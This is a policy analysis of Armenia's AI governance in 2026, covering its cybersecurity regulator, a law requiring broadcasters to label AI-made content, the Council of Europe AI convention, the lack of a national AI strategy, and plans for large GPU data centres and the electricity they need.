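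These deadlines may not bind anyone yet. The general duty to report starts only when the necessary secondary acts take effect, and the state has until 4 January 2027 to adopt them. The article that sets the deadlines contains no such delay, so it is somewhat unclear what an organisation must do in the meantime. Organisations have until July 2027 to assess their risks and write internal security rules. In May 2026 the government approved a list of international security standards. Operators of critical infrastructure must submit certificates under these standards or a national one by 4 January 2028, according to ARKA's *Armenia Approves List of International Cybersecurity Standards*.

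The regulator is the Information Systems Regulatory Commission. Parliament elects its five members, which makes the commission more independent of the cabinet than the data-protection agency. On 25 March 2026, parliament elected two members and the chair, Nerses Yeritsyan, who had been reporting to the prime minister on the Digitalization Strategy, according to the Information Systems Agency of Armenia's *The National Assembly of the Republic of Armenia elected the Chairman* (2026). The commission reported its first meeting on 23 April.

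Its strongest power is to restrict or shut off an organisation's system during a serious incident. It may do so only if the incident endangers other systems, the organisation's own specialist cannot respond in time, no milder measure would work, and the harm to the organisation is not disproportionate. It can also test the defences of critical systems after giving notice and issue binding instructions after a check.

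The commission's powers to punish are more limited. It cannot penalise an organisation for what a routine check finds. If an organisation ignores a lawful request, the commission can ask the organisation's superiors to discipline the person responsible, or ask the sector's own regulator to act. It can also cut the organisation off from state information systems and the data exchange layer. This would be a serious threat to a ministry, which needs other offices' records to do its work, but much less serious for a private factory.

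### The labelling law

Armenia's first rule written for AI is an amendment to the law on audiovisual media. Parliament passed it on 7 April 2026 by 67 votes to none, with six abstentions, and it took effect on 28 April, before the June elections.

The regulation of AI in audiovisual media covers "synthetic content", which *Parliament approves regulation of the use of AI in audiovisual media* (Richter, 2026) defines in two parts. The material must have been made or changed with generative AI, machine learning or other digital technology. It must also be capable of misleading the audience about its origin or authenticity, or about what a person in it said or did, or of seeming plainly at odds with reality. A broadcaster would therefore probably not need a label for using AI to remove background noise from an interview, but would need one for using AI to imitate the speaker's voice.

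There are two labels. Broadcasters must mark content from generative AI or machine learning "Created by AI", and content altered with other digital tools "Subjected to digital processing". The text of the amendment in Legelata's digest shows where the label goes:

| Material | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| Video | On screen throughout, and in the description |
| Audio | At the beginning and at the end, and in the description |
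| Images | On the image, and in the description |
| A programme that is only partly synthetic | Only in the synthetic part |
| Fiction, fantasy, humour and educational programmes | In any one of these ways, or in another form the audience can find and understand |

The audio rule is weaker than the video rule because someone who tunes in halfway through a synthetic speech hears no warning, while a video's warning is visible throughout. The lighter rule for fiction and humour is sensible, since a permanent caption would spoil many jokes, but a satirical deepfake labelled only in its description could still fool people who see a clip of it elsewhere.

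The Television and Radio Commission enforces the law and can impose a fine of AMD 300,000 (about $820), according to PanARMENIAN.Net's *Parliament approves mandatory AI content labeling law* (2026). According to Legelata's digest, a channel that fails to keep its logo on screen faces the same fine, and most fines triple for a repeat violation within a year. These sums are small for a national broadcaster, so the embarrassment of a public sanction may matter more than the money.

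The law's main weakness is that only "audiovisual media service providers" must use the labels. The Republic of Armenia's *On Audiovisual Media* (2020) defines these as bodies that the state has founded or the regulator has authorised, and that prepare programmes and take editorial responsibility for them. This excludes social media platforms and the people who post on them. The Commission's chair, Tigran Hakobyan, said in Armenpress' *TV and Radio Commission proposes internet regulations to curb fake news* that Armenia does not regulate audiovisual content on the internet at all. He named deepfakes among the resulting problems and said the Commission planned to work with the high-tech ministry on a draft law, after resistance to the idea from some NGOs and lawmakers.

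The labelling law applies to a fake video of a politician when a television channel broadcasts it, but not when someone posts it on Facebook. The law also places no duty on companies that make AI tools, whereas the EU's AI Act requires many of them to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Armenia has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but has not ratified it. The cabinet approved the signature in December 2024, and Foreign Minister Ararat Mirzoyan signed in Strasbourg on 27 January 2026. ARKA's *Armenia has joined the Council of Europe framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) wrongly presents the cabinet's approval as accession in its headline.

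Deputy Justice Minister Karen Karapetyan justified the decision to sign the international AI treaty by admitting that Armenia lacks sufficient legal rules on the use of AI (Hovhannisyan, *Armenia to Sign First International Artificial Intelligence Treaty*). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing of the Convention on the Protection of Human Rights* (2026) also presented the treaty as a way to develop such rules with international partners.

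The convention would require Armenia to make sure that AI used by public authorities respects principles such as accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. The state would have to assess risks to human rights and keep records on systems that could significantly affect those rights. It would also have to give people affected by these systems enough information to challenge a decision, and a way to complain. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's obligations directly, as Norway has said it will, or take other measures that serve the same purpose.

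The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, according to the treaty record in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. If Armenia ratified it too, the treaty would still need three more ratifications.

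### An example: finding vulnerable households

Suppose the labour ministry used AI to build the system for assessing social needs that the Government Programme 2026–2031 promises. The system would rank households by need, using data on income, property and health from state registers, and officials would offer help to those ranked as having the greatest need. Suppose also that parliament had passed no special law for the system.

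The labour ministry would have trouble starting because it needs either people's consent or a law that directly provides for this use of their data. Article 16 sets the same condition for decisions that affect their rights. A government strategy would not be enough, nor would the concept on AI in public administration that the high-tech ministry has been drafting. Because health data belong to a specially protected category, the labour ministry would also have to notify the data-protection agency in advance. The agency could then ban all or part of the processing, but it would have to overrule another part of the government.

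Even if parliament passed a law for the system, a family that received no help could still use its rights under the 2015 law. It could ask what data the ministry holds, where they came from and how they are processed, and the ministry would have five working days to answer. The family could also have errors corrected, such as a listing for a car it had sold years ago, and could complain to the agency or go to court.

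It would help much less if the data were correct but the model ranked the family badly. The 2015 law does not require the ministry to:

- tell families, without their asking, that AI ranked them
- explain how the model weighed their income against their health
- have an official review the ranking
- test whether the model disadvantages, say, rural families or people with disabilities

The cybersecurity law treats the ministry's system as critical infrastructure if the ministry uses it to provide services to the public. The ministry must already work to prevent and contain attacks, but it has until July 2027 to complete its risk assessment and until January 2028 to show that it meets a recognised standard. If hackers stole the families' data now, the 2015 law would require the ministry to announce the leak immediately and inform the police and the agency, even if the newer reporting rules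 were not ready. If a model worked as designed but failed to identify poor families, that would not be a cyber incident, so the new regulator would have no reason to step in.

The labelling law does not apply, because a ranking of households is not a broadcast. The AI convention addresses the family's problem most directly, but for now the family cannot rely on it. It covers public authorities and would entitle people to information they could use to challenge the result.

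## The drafting of an AI strategy and how the government presents AI

Armenia has no national AI strategy. Officials have discussed one since 2021, but there is no sign that the cabinet has approved one or that a ministry has published a draft, although some headlines in 2026 suggested that one existed. The government instead has programmes, contracts and targets, mostly for computing power.

### Five proposals and what became of them

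In June 2021 Tigran Avinyan, then caretaker deputy prime minister, argued for a strategy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Armenia*, an article that Armenpress published in full. He thought Armenia was well placed for basic research, meaning work on new algorithms, because it has a strong tradition in mathematics and such research is cheap, mostly requiring a stable internet connection and only in some cases a supercomputer. He expected applied AI to be harder because it needs real-world data, which the state would first have to collect and digitise.

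More than 30 countries had written AI strategies since Canada published its own in 2017. Avinyan wanted Armenia's government, companies and researchers to agree on a vision and specific measures rather than copy a template, and he suggested five measures.

| Avinyan's proposal | Closest equivalent by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doctoral and postdoctoral programmes, and a larger role for AI in universities | A programme to train about 330 graduates in physical AI |
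| Research labs set up with the diaspora and leading foreign institutions | An AI centre at Yerevan State University; a promised national laboratory |
| Special terms to attract highly qualified researchers | Tax refunds for foreign staff of technology firms, not aimed at researchers |
| A public-private venture fund for AI start-ups | A general promise of public-private co-investment in start-ups |
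| Collection and wide availability of data under a single policy | A data catalogue and a law on data sharing; promised Armenian-language datasets |

So the state has at least begun work on most of the list without a strategy. The biggest change since 2021 is the role of computing power, which Avinyan treated as an occasional need and the government now treats as the foundation of its AI policy.

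Little is known about any drafting over the next four years. Vahagn Khachaturyan, then the high-tech minister, told a conference in January 2022 that Armenia could not develop its economy without AI, according to Armenpress' *Armenian government highlights role of AI for economic development*. But he pointed to the Information Systems Management Board, which handles general digital reform, as the body to work with. No working group on an AI strategy seems to have published anything between 2022 and 2025.

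In March 2026, First Deputy Minister Gevorg Mantashyan said that quick, basic steps took priority over long-term strategies for now, ARKA's *Armenia Focuses on Three AI Development Areas* (2026) reported. He named infrastructure, support for innovators, and access to data as the areas for these steps. In May he told an EAEU forum that AI also required responsible governance and long-term strategic methods, according to the Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *First Deputy Minister of High-Tech Industry Gevorg Mantashyan Presents Armenia's Approaches* (2026).

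In July, PanARMENIAN.Net published *Deputy minister presents Armenia AI strategy in Geneva* (2026). Mantashyan had given a podcast interview during the AI for Good Summit on how a small country could become an AI power. The article calls the strategy "ongoing" and lists the subjects he covered, including work with the chipmaker Nvidia and open-source AI in public offices, but cites no document. He was most likely describing what the ministry was already doing.

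The Government Programme 2026–2031 comes closest to a strategy. In its AI chapter, the Government of Armenia promises a specialised AI Office under the ministry to coordinate AI policy, state programmes, access to computing and international cooperation. It also promises:

- open datasets, speech tools and language models for Armenian
- support for companies where AI could raise productivity or exports
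- regular forecasts of which occupations AI will change, followed by retraining

The cabinet plans to judge the results by measures such as the share of companies using AI, the revenue they earn from it and the number of specialists trained, but it gives no current figures or targets for any of these. The only large number it has set for AI is for computing capacity. The chapter does not mention a future AI strategy, so the AI Office may end up coordinating a policy set out only in this list and the draft High-Tech Strategic Programme.

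### The concept on AI in public administration

The government does have a draft concept on one part of the subject, AI in public administration. Justice Minister Srbuhi Galyan cited it when she argued for the ministry's new name, and her remark, which Armenpress reported, seems to be the only public evidence of it.

Galyan did not say who wrote the concept or give a date for its approval. She cited it as an example of the high-tech ministry's responsibilities, so that ministry probably wrote it. The usual next steps would be a public consultation and a cabinet decision, but there was no sign of either by late November. Even after those steps, the government would need a further decision or a law to bind ministries.

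The concept's contents are a matter of guesswork. In the Government Programme, the cabinet promises rules for AI in the public sector based on four principles: a risk-based approach (stricter rules for more dangerous uses), cybersecurity, data protection and human control. The concept probably follows the same principles. Most importantly, nobody outside government can yet tell whether it would make ministries disclose which AI systems they use.

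Some agencies already use AI. Samvel Martirosyan, an information security expert, gave examples in JAMnews' *Armenia bets on AI development, but experts warn of lack of strategy*. The economy ministry uses it to map farmland from satellite images, and the State Revenue Committee uses it to look for anomalies in tax reports. The labour ministry has announced a pilot to identify vulnerable groups. Martirosyan's main complaint is that no one clearly knows how ministries use AI or what data they process. He also said Armenia has no unified strategy for introducing AI.

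His own examples show that the secrecy is not total, but they are a handful of cases that became known one by one. A model that picks out taxpayers for scrutiny is also very different from one that finds wheat fields. The 2015 law lets people ask an office about their own data, but this helps only if they already suspect that the office is using it.

### Who gets computing time

The AI Virtual Institute is the government's main way of supporting AI developers. It is an online platform rather than a research institute. The ministry launched it in July 2025 with the American cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the French AI model developer Mistral AI. AWS offers technical advice and training materials, according to MassisPost's *Armenia Launches National AI Virtual Institute in Partnership with AWS* (2025), while Mistral offers guidance and gives selected grantees free access to its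 models.

The institute did not offer state-funded computing at first, but the cabinet approved a pilot for it on 25 December 2025, according to Armenpress' *Armenia launches pilot program to support AI startups with AWS collaboration*. Residents of Armenia, companies based there and individual entrepreneurs can apply, and successful applicants use AWS's machines. The ministry's *Support for Computational Resources in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* says the wait can be up to three months, which is tolerable for a university project but slow for a start-up with a product to finish. The ministry's summary does not explain how applicants are chosen, and there seem to be no published figures on how many have received computing time.

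A much larger supply should come from Firebird AI, a company headquartered in San Francisco and Yerevan that has been building a data centre in Hrazdan. On 17 April 2026 the ministry agreed to buy $25 million of computing from it. The purchase runs for five years, and the institute will take applications and allocate the computing time, according to the ministry's *$25 million investment to boost AI innovations in Armenia* (2026). ARKA's *Armenia's Virtual Institute of Artificial Intelligence to Provide Access to Firebird AI* (2026) reported that Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, then the minister, had said in January that he expected access to begin by 2027.

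Hayrapetyan also said that Firebird was giving Armenia better terms than it would offer abroad. This is hard to check because the announcements give a total price but not the number of GPU-hours it buys. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the contract's $5 million a year would keep about 285 GPUs running around the clock. This would be a real help to university groups and small firms, but it is tiny compared with what the cabinet has promised for 2031.

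### The target of 100,000 GPUs

The cabinet approved a target for computing capacity on 20 August 2026 as part of the Government Programme. Armenia is to have the equivalent of at least 100,000 GPUs, or 35,000 per million inhabitants, which is about the same total. Researchers, schools, start-ups, industry and the public sector in Armenia are to have access to at least 10 per cent of this capacity.

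Nobody has published a total for the GPUs already installed. The known pieces are:

- Firebird's first phase in Hrazdan, with about 6,000 GPUs
- Eleveight AI's data centre in Gagarin, which opened on 1 June 2026 and uses Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips
- a supercomputer for Yerevan State University, for which the government paid $10 million

Firebird's first phase would therefore supply about 6 per cent of the target. The domestic share, 10,000 GPUs, is larger than that phase. At the same assumed price of $2 an hour, using all of it would cost about $175 million a year. The government has not promised to pay for this, and "access" could mean only that Armenian customers may buy the capacity. Few start-ups could afford much of it without a subsidy.

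Firebird's partners make the position sound stronger. At the signing in April, Nvidia vice president Rev Lebaredian said the first phase put Armenia alongside countries like Germany, and that the second would put it among the world's top five by total number of GPUs by the end of 2026 (Armenpress' *Firebird AI deal could propel Armenia into world's top five*). The comparison with Germany looks wrong, since the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich alone has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Firebird's chief executive, Alexander Yesayan, claimed that Armenia had permission for more chips than the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, but a company with an import licence still has to buy the chips, house them and find electricity for them.

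Electricity may be the hardest part. In June 2026 Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan told parliament that about a year earlier Armenia had been looking for ways to use surplus electricity, but that it now had to think about new power stations because of the AI factories. Armenpress' *Pashinyan: AI development in Armenia requires new energy generation capacity* (2026) gives no estimate of how much power the factories need.

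A current Nvidia GPU, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs roughly 2 kilowatts. On that assumption, 100,000 of them would draw about 200 megawatts continuously, close to half the output of Armenia's nuclear power station. The Government Programme includes 1,000 megawatts of new solar plants and 800 megawatts of storage. Solar plants average perhaps a fifth or a sixth of their rated capacity over a year, so the new ones would generate about as much electricity as the GPUs alone would use. The storage figure is for how much power could be delivered at once, not for how many hours, which matters because the GPUs would run all night.

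The cabinet does not name the type of GPU its target counts. A new chip can do the work of several older ones, so if the government took an older chip as its unit, it could meet the target with far fewer machines and less electricity.

### The physical-AI programme

In November 2026 Armenia approved a seven-year programme for physical AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Yerevan State University, the National Polytechnic University and the American University of Armenia will take part. The state is putting AMD 1.684 billion (just over $4 million) into the first phase, mostly for researchers' salaries and infrastructure, and expects private companies to add funding, according to Xinhua's *Armenia launches 7-year program to develop physical AI* (2026).

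The programme has specific targets, which the AI chapter lacks. Over seven years it should produce about 330 graduates, ten major research grants, 20 papers in international journals, five start-ups or spin-offs and one patent. These targets are modest. Twenty papers is about one a year from each university, and many single research groups publish more. The graduates, about 47 a year, are probably the most valuable part, because Avinyan complained in 2021 that young researchers had to leave Armenia to develop.

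### Growth at home, sovereignty and trust abroad

Officials speaking to Armenian audiences talk mainly about growth. Pashinyan told MPs in June that AI and TRIPP, a planned US-backed transit route through southern Armenia, would together secure annual growth of at least 6 per cent (Armenpress' *Pashinyan sees at least 6% economic growth from U.S. agreements* (2026)). Finance Minister Vahe Hovhannisyan was more careful that month, citing international estimates that AI could add 0.8 to 1 percentage point to growth and warning that it could also affect existing jobs (ARKA's *Armenia's Finance Minister Assesses the Risks and Impact of AI* (2026)). Such estimates may not hold for Armenia, where much of the early investment will go on imported chips.

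Pashinyan credits much of the progress to a memorandum on AI and technology that he signed with President Donald Trump in Washington on 8 August 2025. The opposition had dismissed it as meaningless, and he answered by pointing to the data centre in Gagarin, the one due to open in Hrazdan and the university's AI centre. It is hard to tell how much the memorandum contributed, because the government had announced the Hrazdan project in the summer of 2025 and used its own money to pay for the supercomputer. But exporting Nvidia's best chips from the United States requires a licence, and Martirosyan says Washington grants these only as a political decision based on trust.

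In the EAEU, the government presents AI as a matter of sovereignty. Deputy Prime Minister Mher Grigoryan told the bloc's heads of government in March 2026 that developing "our own digital platforms and AI algorithms" would minimise external risks (ARKA's *Armenia adheres to the principle of open and transparent development of AI* (2026)). In Astana in May, he supported a joint statement on responsible AI and called for a clear legal framework, explainable, auditable algorithms, and human oversight of decisions (ARKA's *Armenia supports initiatives for responsible AI development within the EAEU* (2026)).

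This is hard to reconcile with what Armenia is building. Its computing depends on American chips and licences, its start-ups train their models on Amazon's cloud, and its partner for AI models is French. Grigoryan may have had a weaker kind of sovereignty in mind. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia backs AI development within EAEU* reported that he also spoke in Astana of teaching machines to understand "our languages, texts and cultural heritage", and the plan for open Armenian-language models fits that well. Armenia itself does not have the legal framework he recommended to the bloc.

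A month later, on 25 June, Armenia and the United States signed a joint declaration on AI at the Pax Silica Summit, part of an American initiative on technology supply chains. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia, U.S. sign AI cooperation statement* (2026) lists three priorities: regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on supply chains, and more private investment. The second covers energy, critical minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors. Both the declaration and Grigoryan's speeches are about trust, but in Astana trust depended on whether people could check an algorithm, while in Washington it had more to do with who supplies the technology. A government could pursue both, but it would have to choose if a future AI law required costly audits that American investors opposed.

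Armenia's relationship with France also covers defence. The two countries declared a strategic partnership on 5 May 2026, and in June Hayrapetyan said at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris that AI was fast becoming a basic technology of defence (the ministry's *Armenia as a Hub for Defence Innovation and AI* (2026)). Avinyan had also hoped in 2021 that AI would give Armenia a military advantage.

Davit Tadevosyan, who became minister in August, has so far kept to his predecessor's themes. In September he met technology companies to discuss the predictability of investment. On 23 November Aravot reported that he had told a panel on governments in the AI race that the aim was a complete and competitive ecosystem as well as the use of AI tools. On 9 October the Ministry of High-Tech Industry and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced a memorandum with UNDP, the UN's development agency, though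 it is unclear how much of it concerns AI. On 30 October the ministry reported that Tadevosyan had discussed technology cooperation with Iran's ambassador. Even if they never mentioned AI, the subject is delicate because Armenia's data centres rely on American export licences.

### What officials say about risk

Hayrapetyan gave the fullest official account of AI's risks in a July 2026 interview with Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. He said AI can multiply mistakes as well as efficiency. According to PanARMENIAN.Net, the dangers he named were bias, threats to privacy and cybersecurity, too much reliance on generated content, and a lack of transparency. He wanted AI to support human decisions rather than replace them, and called for AI literacy to become a national priority.

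These are sensible concerns about ordinary uses of AI in offices and companies. Officials appear to have said little or nothing publicly about the risks of the most advanced systems, such as people losing control of them or using them to develop weapons. Armenia has more reason to consider these risks than most small countries, which could leave them to the states where the leading developers work. Firebird plans to sell computing power abroad, so the government will need a view on what foreign customers may do with it.

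### Whether to act before writing a strategy

The government's case for acting first is fairly strong for data centres. Export licences depend on American politics, and investors can take their chips to other countries. Lebaredian urged Armenia to move quickly while it had Washington's support. Martirosyan, despite his criticism, agrees that a country that doesn't act in time loses its chance. A strategy written in 2021 along Avinyan's lines would also have underestimated the need for computing power, and the Digitalization Strategy shows that much of the work can remain undone even after a plan is approved.

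The same argument is much weaker for AI inside ministries, because no licence would expire if the tax authority first had to explain how its system selects people for checks. Martirosyan warns that AI without a clear purpose and qualified staff wastes public money and creates new security vulnerabilities. He wants the state to run its own models on infrastructure it controls. He also says that many senior officials already rely heavily on AI for management decisions, and that almost all of them use it individually. The government could address much of this without a full strategy by publishing the draft concept and a list of the systems that ministries use.

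Electricity is a harder case for the government because the two approaches were never really alternatives there. Data centres can be built faster than the power stations that supply them, so someone has to estimate demand before the chips arrive. The cabinet now promises to match the growth of computing to that of the energy system, but it made this promise after the first AI factory had opened and two months after Pashinyan told parliament that the electricity surplus was no longer enough.
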